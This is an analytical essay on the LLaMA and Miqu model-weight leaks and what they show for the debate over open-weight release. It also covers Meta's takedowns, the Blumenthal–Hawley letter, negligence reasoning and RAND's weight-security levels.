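# The LLaMA and Miqu Weight Leaks as Evidence in the Open-Weight Release Debate

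## How the LLaMA and Miqu weights got out

In the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, people put complete working copies of two companies' language models on the internet without permission. Meta was giving LLaMA only to approved researchers when a copy appeared on the message board 4chan in March 2023. Miqu appeared in January 2024 and turned out to be an older model that Mistral, a Paris start-up, had given to selected customers. Both leaks come up in the debate over whether AI developers should publish their models for anyone to download. Some people take them as evidence that restrictions on who gets a model cannot hold, while others conclude that developers guard their models poorly and should be held responsible for leaks they could have foreseen.

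### Weights, and who holds them

Both leaks exposed a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before, and its weights determine the prediction. Researchers also call weights parameters, so a "65-billion-parameter model" has 65 billion of them. Producing weights is expensive, but copying them only requires a download. *LLaMA*, Meta's 2023 paper on the model by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, reports that training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors.

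Anyone who has the weights file can run and alter the model without needing anything more from the developer. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* notes that users who have LLaMA's weights can retrain the model for whatever purpose they like. For the same reason, nobody can recall a copy. A developer can revoke a licence, and Meta's licence for LLaMA ended automatically on any breach, but revocation changes only the holder's legal rights, and the file still works as before.

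A developer that wants other people to use its model has to decide whether to release the weights. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send text and get text back through an app or an API (an interface for other programs). OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT this way. When LLaMA leaked, The Decoder pointed out that this let OpenAI control applications and filter out violent or sexual content. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, even if the licence restricts how they can be used. Meta later released Llama 2 this way.

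Gated release falls between open release and hosted access: the developer gives copies of the weights to approved recipients, who promise not to pass them on. "Restricted release" is a useful general term for both gated release and hosted access, but only gated release puts the weights on other people's machines from the first day and relies on a promise to keep them there. LLaMA and Miqu were both gated releases, and both leaked, meaning that someone published the weights without permission.

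### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company offered four sizes, of roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and argued that smaller models would let researchers without large computing budgets study the technology. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks.

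Meta said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but it limited access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, to be approved case by case under a noncommercial licence meant to "prevent misuse". Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions Meta published with the *LLaMA* code, those approved received an email containing a signed URL, a web address with the authorisation built in, which works for anyone who has it. The New York Times (2023) later reported that Meta released the model to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

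The licence these recipients accepted did not flatly ban giving someone else a copy. Under Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, the permission was personal, and a recipient could not transfer or sublicense it. But the same clause allowed the recipient to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for noncommercial research, and another clause set out which notices had to accompany any copies handed on. An anonymous upload for the whole internet is still hard to fit under "solely for your non-commercial research purposes".

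Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA held for about a week. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reports that a torrent of the model appeared on 4chan on Friday 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, and says a user called "llamanon" posted it in a long-running chatbot thread on the site's technology board. A torrent lets people fetch a large file in pieces from one another, so each downloader can become a distributor and there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop noted that somebody then filed a request on Meta's page at GitHub, the code-sharing site, asking the company to add the torrent link.

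The leaker had also mistakenly left a working download link in one of the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, started the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. He told The Verge, in an interview whose transcript he published, that he found the link while looking through the files that had already arrived (Presser, 2023). Meta had sent the link to the leaker, and it still downloaded the weights directly from Meta's servers, many times faster than the torrent. Presser announced the find on Twitter that weekend, and Meta shut the link off within two hours.

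Presser shrugged at first, then realised that he could host the files himself. Distributing files that large usually costs thousands of dollars in data-transfer fees, but he knew of a storage service that charged none. He kept his notes and a download script in a GitHub repository called *llama-dl*. In an early version, he noted at 2:43 a.m. US Central time that Meta had closed the link, and at 3:58 that his mirror was up. The full set came to 219 GB, he wrote in a later version, which works out at two bytes for each of the roughly 117 billion parameters in the four models together. When he tested the download, the full set took 98 minutes. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the weights, but this was a guess, and the torrent was spreading copies at the same time.

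Presser thought Meta could have identified the leaker, because it had presumably generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could look up the one in the torrent. He doubted that the leaker worked at Meta, since the company had been sending links to outsiders. Analytics India Magazine described a unique identifier in the leaked model itself, put there to catch leakers. Presser's account is first-hand and more specific, and it places the identifying mark in a link inside a file distributed with the weights. If he is right, a more careful leaker could have deleted that file and left nothing to trace. None of the coverage at the time reported that Meta had named anyone.

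According to Meta's download instructions, links for later Llama models have stricter limits and expire after 24 hours or five downloads. Such a limit would have disabled the leaker's link before many strangers could use it, but would not have affected the torrent.

People who had the weights quickly got them running on modest hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, takes up about 130 GB, too much for any single graphics card of the time to hold in memory. Quantising a model shrinks it by storing each weight at lower precision. By 5 March a user of the forum Hacker News had run the largest model at one byte per parameter on a single rented card with 80 GB of memory, for about $1.50 an hour. Presser quoted the user's comment in his notes. He also found that the poor output users had complained about came largely from bad default settings in Meta's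 sample code, and he published better ones.

### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that the company's goal was to share advanced models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). The statement acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and added, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk.

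Meanwhile Meta went after the copies. Its tool was the takedown notice, a demand under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that a website remove material that infringes copyright. Copies had turned up on both GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounted. Within days of the leak Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, posted a staff message about one user's upload. It informed the user that Meta had requested a takedown and considered the upload an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue warned other users against uploading the weights. (Vice attributed the message to GitHub, apparently confusing the two sites.)

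On 20 March, more than two weeks after the 4chan post, OpSec Online, a contractor acting for Meta, asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository. *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) stated that most of the repository's forks, the copies other users had made of it, infringed to the same extent. Because the network contained more than a hundred repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them, including the original.

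Presser's repository contained only a page of notes and a short script, so the takedown was smaller than the number makes it sound. The weights were on the storage service and in the torrent, and the notice to GitHub affected neither.

Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, reports that GitHub restored the repository after the affected user sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. This account is second-hand, but it fits GitHub's procedure. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who thinks a notice is mistaken can send a counter-notice, and GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

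Copies of the weights stayed online after the leak. In August 2026, a public site still hosted a re-upload of the smallest LLaMA model, with a note asking people to use it only if Meta had approved their access and they had lost their own copy.

### Miqu

The second leak began around 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model labelled "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. The upload did not name the model's developer, so people had to guess who had made it. The same day, an anonymous poster, possibly the same person, linked to it on 4chan.

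The *miqu-1-70b* page held three quantised files, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. A model with the 70 billion parameters given in the name would take up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Quantisation reduced the files to between a fifth and a third of that size, which made the model somewhat less accurate but much easier to run at home.

People who tried the model found it surprisingly good. The Decoder reported in *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, in most community tests, and came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark. The uploader had noted that the model expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "Miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some users suspected that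 Mistral itself had leaked the model as a stunt, which was plausible because the company had released Mixtral by torrent.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the Miqu leak on X by 31 January, the date in the URL of Slashdot's report. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of the company's early-access customers. He wrote that the leaked files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to start work quickly with "a few selected customers", and had finished the main part of the training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B.

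A watermark here is a hidden mark in a copy of the weights that can show where the copy came from. Mensch's post is evidence that Mistral's watermark existed, but he did not explain how it worked or say whether the company used it to identify the customer.

He proposed an edit to the model's description on Hugging Face, under the title "Might consider attribution", but did not publicly ask for the files to be removed. VentureBeat and The Decoder both noted this, and The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to ask. All three files were still there ten months later.

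### The two leaks compared

Each leak started from a copy that the developer had deliberately shared, and no break-in has been reported in either case. For LLaMA, this is an inference from the link in the torrent, which points to an approved applicant. For Miqu, it rests on Mensch's statement that the leaker was an employee of a customer that had received the model.

Meta and Mistral had shared their models with very different numbers of recipients. Meta had sent LLaMA to about 4,000 outside researchers. Mistral never published a figure. Mensch described the recipients as a few selected customers, but he also said the company had distributed the model "quite openly".

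The leaked LLaMA files could be traced, if at all, through a download link that the leaker forgot to remove, while Mistral had marked the Miqu weights themselves. Meta's publicly known evidence was more likely to identify the leaker, but its visible effort went into copyright notices against the sites and users spreading the model. Mistral said only that its leaker was a customer's employee, asked for credit, and let the files stay up.

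## The case that restricted release cannot hold

Both leaks seem to have started with someone who had the developer's permission to hold the weights. People who think restricted release cannot hold find this unsurprising. They argue that if enough people have a model, one of them will post it, and that it cannot then be withdrawn from circulation. Many add that secrecy achieves little anyway, because another developer will soon publish something as good. Advocates often treat these points as one argument, but they rest on different evidence, and the leaks support some of them much better than others.

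### Somebody will leak

Within days of the 4chan post, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, discussed the leak in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They focused mainly on whether misuse would follow and took no position on whether developers should publish language models openly. A colleague asked why anyone would leak the model, and one of the pair replied in a comment below the article that thousands of people had access and that the chance of at least one of them wanting to leak it was "very high".

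The same comment suggests some motives for leaking: many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard these models, and many are angry at being denied "these cool toys to play with". Someone who leaks a model for these reasons means no harm, so screening applicants for bad intentions would probably not catch them.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that n people can copy the file, and that each of them leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. All of them keep their promise with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one person in a thousand is a leaker (p = 0.001), the chance grows like this:

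| People able to copy the file | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Meta had sent LLaMA to about 4,000 outside researchers. The one-in-a-thousand leak rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true rate, but Meta's odds look poor even at much lower rates. For a 50% chance of keeping the file private among 4,000 people, each recipient's chance of leaking it could be no more than about one in 5,800.

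Real recipients are not independent, because they read the same forums and share the same grievances. If they tend to leak together or not at all, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same average p. But recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak, which raises that chance, since one person determined to leak is enough.

The n in the formula counts people, not companies, so a few customers could have been enough for Miqu to leak. If, for illustration, five companies each had 40 people with access to the weights, n would be 200 and the chance of a leak would be 18%. A developer can try to lower p by marking each copy, but a mark deters only people who know about it and expect the developer to act on it. Miqu leaked even though Mistral had watermarked it.

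The best reply is that this arithmetic is correct, and is a reason for developers who want to keep their weights to give them to very few people. When p is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on n times p, so halving the number of people with the file lowers the risk about as much as halving each person's chance of leaking it. The arithmetic is a strong objection to a wide gated release like LLaMA's, but a much weaker one to hosted access, where users do not count towards n. In October 2023, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, and that outsiders used its most capable models through an API.

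Staff who can copy the weights still count towards n. Anthropic, another developer that offers its models as a hosted service, had roughly 300 employees at about that time. Under the table's assumptions, the chance of a leak would be 26% if all of them could have copied the weights and 2% if only 20 could.

Keeping n small excludes some researchers. According to the comment on LLaMA, some research needs the weights themselves, including work on whether language models build an internal picture of the world and some work on bias and safety. Meta had set up its gated release for exactly these researchers, and hosted access avoids the leak largely by denying them the weights.

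Mark Zuckerberg's argument about theft applies to hosted access too. In a July 2024 essay reported by TIME, he wrote that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing advanced weights. He argued that closing models would therefore leave the weights with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, objected that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal, "but his solution is just to give it to them for free".

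Miotti's line is a good one, but it doesn't address Zuckerberg's premise that the adversary gets the model either way. A stronger objection to that premise is that a spy agency that steals a model has strong reason to keep it secret, so even a successful theft would not make the weights available to anyone with an internet connection, the way the LLaMA leak did. Hosted access could therefore fail to keep a model from China and still keep it from everyone else.

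### Copies outlast takedowns

Meta's takedown notices got some copies of LLaMA removed from websites but did not affect the torrent. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to contain the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese" (interview in Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*).

The fullest statement of this argument that cites the leak is a memo a Google researcher wrote for colleagues. The memo also leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors). They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The memo's timeline lists the LLaMA leak under the heading "The Inevitable Happens".

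People quickly built on the leaked weights. By 12 March someone had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and the programmer Eric Wang showed how to do that training within hours on one consumer graphics card. By 18 March LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook.

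Wang's method, low-rank adaptation, produces a much smaller file than ordinary retraining. Ordinary retraining changes a table of weights by adding another table of the same size, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation builds the added table by multiplying two thin ones. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, for example, they hold a total of 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. The memo's author put the reduction at up to several thousand times.

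People can share such a file separately from the original weights, and the author concluded that this made it independent of Meta's licence. A lawyer might dispute that, since the file is useless without LLaMA. But even if a website deleted every copy of LLaMA's weights, it could still host many adaptations that anyone who had kept the original could use.

Takedowns can still reduce the number of users, because someone who is only curious will often give up when the obvious link is dead. It is hard to say how many people did so with LLaMA.

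There is better evidence that the legal restrictions held companies back. The Google author conceded that the licence still ruled out commercial use. Individuals could experiment because "personal use" gave them some cover and suing them one by one was impractical, but corporations could not. This fits what Meta's leaders heard after the leak. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told Goldman that people wrote to say "You have to open-source that stuff", because a whole industry could grow from it. Goldman's examples of what such users had in mind include a law firm training its own specialised model. Anyone at that firm could have found the torrent, but the firm lacked permission to use the model commercially. It would hardly have needed to ask for an open release if it could have used the leaked copy for business.

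Still, a fraudster does not care about a licence, so takedowns are a limited reply: they mostly stop the people who worry a cautious developer least. But permanence is a poor argument for open release, because copies that the developer publishes are just as permanent, which gives it a reason to think hard before releasing the first one. An advocate of openness must also show that the first copy will get out whatever the developer does, and the frequency of leaks does not show that for hosted models.

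### Others will publish something as good

After Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA's release in June 2023, several critics told VentureBeat that the senators were worrying about the wrong thing. One of them, Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam. But he argued that it was smaller and less capable than the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than what volunteers had already published. The open collective EleutherAI had released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 65 billion for the largest LLaMA.

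Meanwhile the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better still. He said it therefore "wouldn't have made much difference" whether Meta had released LLaMA.

Manning's argument was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. He still urged governments and researchers to develop rules for large models, and thought it was often better to regulate the use of a technology than access to it.

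Vipul Ved Prakash ran Together, a company behind an open project to recreate LLaMA's training data. He called the letter a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He also compared LLaMA to programming languages, which society does not restrict even though people can use them to write malicious programs.

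Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, was more worried about pressure on developers. He called the senators' letter a "nasty gram" with an implied "or else", and feared that lawmakers would regulate open models through intimidation rather than legislation. His complaint may be fair, but it doesn't address whether a developer can prevent its weights from leaking.

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, asked what the US government could do about Falcon, a UAE model that shares his name by coincidence. Some months later he told VentureBeat that companies worried about their weights leaking were "too late", because people knew how to train models and free weights were already available. The Google author had reached the same conclusion in the spring, writing in the memo that control over how people use a model "is a fiction" if anyone with forbidden purposes can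 pick a freely available one instead. Google was also losing know-how whenever a researcher left for a job elsewhere.

These arguments are about competition, though, and would be just as strong if no weights had leaked. The Emirati institute's release of Falcon did not depend on the LLaMA leak. At most, the leak sped up open development, since much of the early tinkering described in the memo used LLaMA's weights. By 28 March 2023 the chip company Cerebras had trained its own models from scratch and released them, and according to the Google memo, the community no longer depended on LLaMA.

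The argument also applies only to models that somebody is willing to match and give away. In 2023 this was much truer of LLaMA than of the strongest hosted models, which is why Manning could call LLaMA's release acceptable without saying the same of the others. A temporary lead can also still be valuable. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations "within months", but that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable".

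The replication argument does have force against one company restricting release alone. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a newsletter article of June 2026, counted six major laboratories publishing competitive open-weight models. The others continued publishing them after Meta stopped that spring.

None of these statements refers to Miqu, in most cases because they predate it. Zuckerberg wrote his 2026 essay after both leaks, but he mentions neither.

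### Meta's own releases after the leak

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the 4chan post, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, free for research and commercial use. It withheld the training data and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The timing alone does not show that the leak caused the release. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, attributed the release to the leak a day later, writing that Meta had given up trying to "order the tide to go back" and embraced the release. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, lists the same events in the same order but draws no causal conclusion.

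The best evidence for a connection is LeCun's account to Goldman. He said the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. People messaged him, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, which led to weekly calls about whether to open the next version. Some executives worried about giving away a product they might want to sell, and about the legal consequences if somebody used the model for hacking. LeCun said Zuckerberg eventually settled the question by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

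If LeCun remembers correctly, the leak did contribute, but by showing how many people wanted the model rather than by convincing Meta that restrictions were hopeless. Clegg's remark about Swiss cheese is the closest any Meta executive came to saying that they were. Meta might well have noticed the demand without a leak, since more than 100,000 people had applied for access.

Meta had other reasons to open Llama 2. LeCun had asked about open-sourcing his research before he took the job in 2013, and he and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research laboratory, thought that an open Llama 2 would improve faster and more cheaply and help Meta catch up with its rivals. According to The New York Times, LeCun's scientists in Paris had wanted to release an earlier bot openly, but Meta's legal and policy teams had pushed back. Restricting access to LLaMA was itself a recent precaution. Meta had opened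 a science model called Galactica to everyone in November 2022 and withdrawn the demo after three days of criticism. None of this shows that Llama 2 would have stayed closed if LLaMA had never leaked.

Zuckerberg never promised to open everything. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reported that in 2023 he defended openness partly because the models were still limited, and acknowledged that superintelligence would change the calculation. Fortune (2025) noted that he had expressed a similar reservation on a podcast in 2024.

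On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. People could use it on Meta's website, but only selected users had API access, as noted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about model releases. On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger Meta model. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). On 15 October it released an open version of Muse Spark. This version has 816 billion parameters and some limits on commercial use, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

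This return had little to do with leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, pointed to Chinese competition and to Meta's need to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg argued that a few institutions should not control the technology.

Meta still keeps its best model, Muse Wonder, on its own servers. Citing security and performance, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta made each of these 2026 models either hosted or open, rather than returning to gated release. Even after the LLaMA leak, Meta evidently thinks that hosted access can hold, at least for long enough to be worth the trouble.

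## The senators' letter and the case for security and accountability

If somebody will always leak a model, its developer can foresee the leak. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, complained on that basis in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, three months after the 4chan post. They argued that Meta could have predicted LLaMA's spread and so should answer for it. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

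### What the senators wrote

The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks in their letter (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023). They remarked that Meta called the release a leak even though its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. They never accused Meta of posting the files, but they hinted that the company did not much mind. They wrote that the model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably" and that Meta "should have known" it would spread.

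The senators' hint is weak, since Meta spent March 2023 sending takedown notices, but Meta's wording gave some grounds for it. The abstract of the *LLaMA* paper describes a release to the research community, while the conclusion calls the models "released openly". The senators also called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive". Meta had vetted applicants, so "unrestrained" is wrong, but "permissive" is fair for a release to some 4,000 people.

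The senators conceded that access to the full model allows research and testing that is harder with closed systems such as GPT-4, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could entrench those companies. But they worried that a developer cannot update a model to stop abuse once its weights are public, as it can with a hosted model. They limited this claim to "this stage of technology's development".

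The senators asked nine questions and gave Meta until 15 June to answer. The most important was whether Meta had assessed, before the release, how likely LLaMA was to reach people it had not approved and what would follow. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had used to stop the weights from spreading. They wanted to know what Meta had done since the leak to track copies and get them removed, how it had tried to train the model against misuse, and whether it had changed its sharing policies. They also asked whether Meta had a threshold, such as a level of capability or a number of parameters, above which it would not release a model to the public.

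The senators asked whether Meta had considered alternatives to gated release, either giving researchers an API or letting them run the model in a "sandbox", a restricted environment that Meta provided. Unlike an API, a sandbox might have allowed some research on the weights themselves without letting anyone keep a copy, though Meta would have had to pay for the computing and researchers would have had less freedom to experiment.

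The last two questions, about whether Meta trained its models on its users' data, had little to do with the leak. The LLaMA paper had already partly answered them by listing seven public sources of training data. Two-thirds of the mixture came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

### How the letter's evidence holds up

To show how little Meta had done to prevent misuse, the senators compared how LLaMA and ChatGPT responded to a request for a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. But a base version of GPT-3 would have made a fairer comparison, because LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue text, while OpenAI had further trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, the fact sheet that came with the model, warned that LLaMA had no training with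 human feedback and could therefore produce toxic or offensive text.

The test does show that the public had obtained a capable model with no training to refuse harmful requests. Adding such training before the release would not have protected anyone for long, because people who have the weights can remove it with further training. The senators' question about who could get the weights therefore matters more than their question about how Meta had trained the model.

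The senators' deepfake statistic is wrong. They wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, to make pornographic deepfakes that "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". According to the headline of the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The article is also older than Stable Diffusion, so its figure can't describe how people used that model.

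The senators gave two examples involving LLaMA. Some people had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca, its chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. The headline they cited for the takedown also mentions rising costs, which they left out. The Alpaca case supports their point about control better than their point about abuse, because Stanford could close the demonstration it hosted, but doing so had no effect on the leaked LLaMA weights. The senators also mentioned that criminals had used ChatGPT for malware and phishing, which shows that hosting a model does not prevent misuse either.

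In their harshest passage, the senators wrote that Meta "stunningly" appeared not to have considered the ethical implications of releasing LLaMA, and had published little about its testing beyond measurements of bias. The LLaMA paper does have a section on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta's researchers gave the models about 100,000 prompts and scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for a polite and unbiased answer, the average score rose from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest. They also asked questions designed to draw out false answers, and the largest model answered truthfully 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3. They wrote that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". The model card has a section headed "Ethical considerations" and lists misinformation as a risk.

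All of this is about what the model might write. Neither the card nor the paper's risk section covers the possibility that the weights would reach people Meta had not approved, even though Meta had set up an application process to prevent misuse. The senators were therefore unfair to say that Meta had published almost nothing on ethics, but they had found a real gap that was directly relevant to a leak.

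### What came of the letter

Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but he told a staff meeting that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have sent one privately. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, from a later inquiry, cites an October 2023 letter from Meta that the office kept on file.

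The senators' letter did not visibly make Meta more cautious. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that the company was preparing its next version for commercial use. Llama 2 came out on 18 July, six weeks after the letter.

On 14 June, the day before Meta's deadline, the senators introduced a broader bill on Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would have removed that shield for claims related to generative AI. The announcement, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), gave deepfakes as the example. The bill went to the Commerce Committee the same day, and ProPublica's *S.1993* (2023) lists no later action.

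The subcommittee discussed weight theft at a hearing on 25 July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a company might spend millions of dollars training a model only for a state or a criminal group to steal it (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). Blumenthal observed that AI companies seemed to have no obligation to report incidents and nowhere to report them. Amodei and the other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, supported a reporting requirement.

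In September the two senators published a one-page framework for an AI law. It would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent body that could audit them. To get a licence, developers would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework also called for export controls on advanced models and for letting people sue over harm from AI.

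The page from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office does not mention LLaMA, leaks, open models or weight security. A licensing body could have asked developers how they planned to protect their weights, but the senators did not list this as a condition, and LLaMA might have been too weak to need a licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as proposed.

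### Who should answer for a foreseeable leak

The senators did not explain why a company should be held responsible when someone else breaks a promise. The obvious argument is that the developer decides how many people get the file and on what terms, while a leak can harm people who had no say in those decisions. The leaker is more to blame, but is usually anonymous and could not pay for serious damage.

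American courts have a rule of thumb, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, for deciding whether failing to take a precaution is negligent. It is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution only lowers the probability of harm, the reduction in P replaces P in the formula.

At the illustrative leak rate of one person in a thousand, sending LLaMA to 300 researchers instead of 4,000 would have cut the chance of a leak from 98% to 26%. By Hand's rule, Meta should have limited access this way if the research lost by excluding the other 3,700 was worth less than 72% of the harm a leak would do.

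Both sides of the debate can accept that a leak was likely, but they disagree about L, the harm it would do. Christopher Manning thought LLaMA added little to what people could already download, so he would put L close to zero, and then hardly any precaution would be justified. The senators' phrase "should have known" addresses only whether the leak was foreseeable. They also needed to show that it would do substantial harm, because a developer is responsible for a foreseeable leak only to the extent that the leak matters.

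Developers could also hold leakers to account. LLaMA's download link and Miqu's watermark offered a way to trace them, but neither company is publicly known to have penalised anyone, so there is no public example to deter future leakers. Mistral may have dealt with its customer privately, and Meta may have been unable to identify the leaker from the link.

Neither Meta nor Mistral had a strong reason to take legal action over the leaks. Both leaks had drawn favourable attention to the models, and pursuing a researcher or a customer in court would have lost the companies goodwill without recovering the files. This is a decent argument for imposing an outside duty on developers, because the harm from a leak may fall mostly on other people.

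Bloomberg, the financial data company, had much more to lose. *BloombergGPT* (2023), published weeks after the LLaMA leak, describes a language model for finance and explains why the company would not share the weights. It considers options from open release to no access at all, and notes that even selective access for researchers "isn't a guarantee that the model cannot be leaked". Bloomberg's main concern was the training data. People who have a model's weights can sometimes extract long passages of the text it was trained on, and Bloomberg sells access to data it has collected over decades. The company did publish notes on how the training had gone.

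Bloomberg's caution shows that a developer could recognise the risk of a leak in March 2023 and choose not to take it. It doesn't show that Meta was reckless by the standards of the time, because Meta had trained LLaMA only on public data and a leak could expose little that it needed to keep secret.

### RAND's five security levels

A duty to guard weights needs a standard for adequate protection. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposed one after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND wrote that there was already "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly. The footnote cites press reports on Mistral and Meta but does not specify which case is the arguable one.

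RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five grades by skill and resources. Each of its five security levels is the protection a developer needs against attackers of the matching grade:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and hostile insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by capable spy agencies |
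| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

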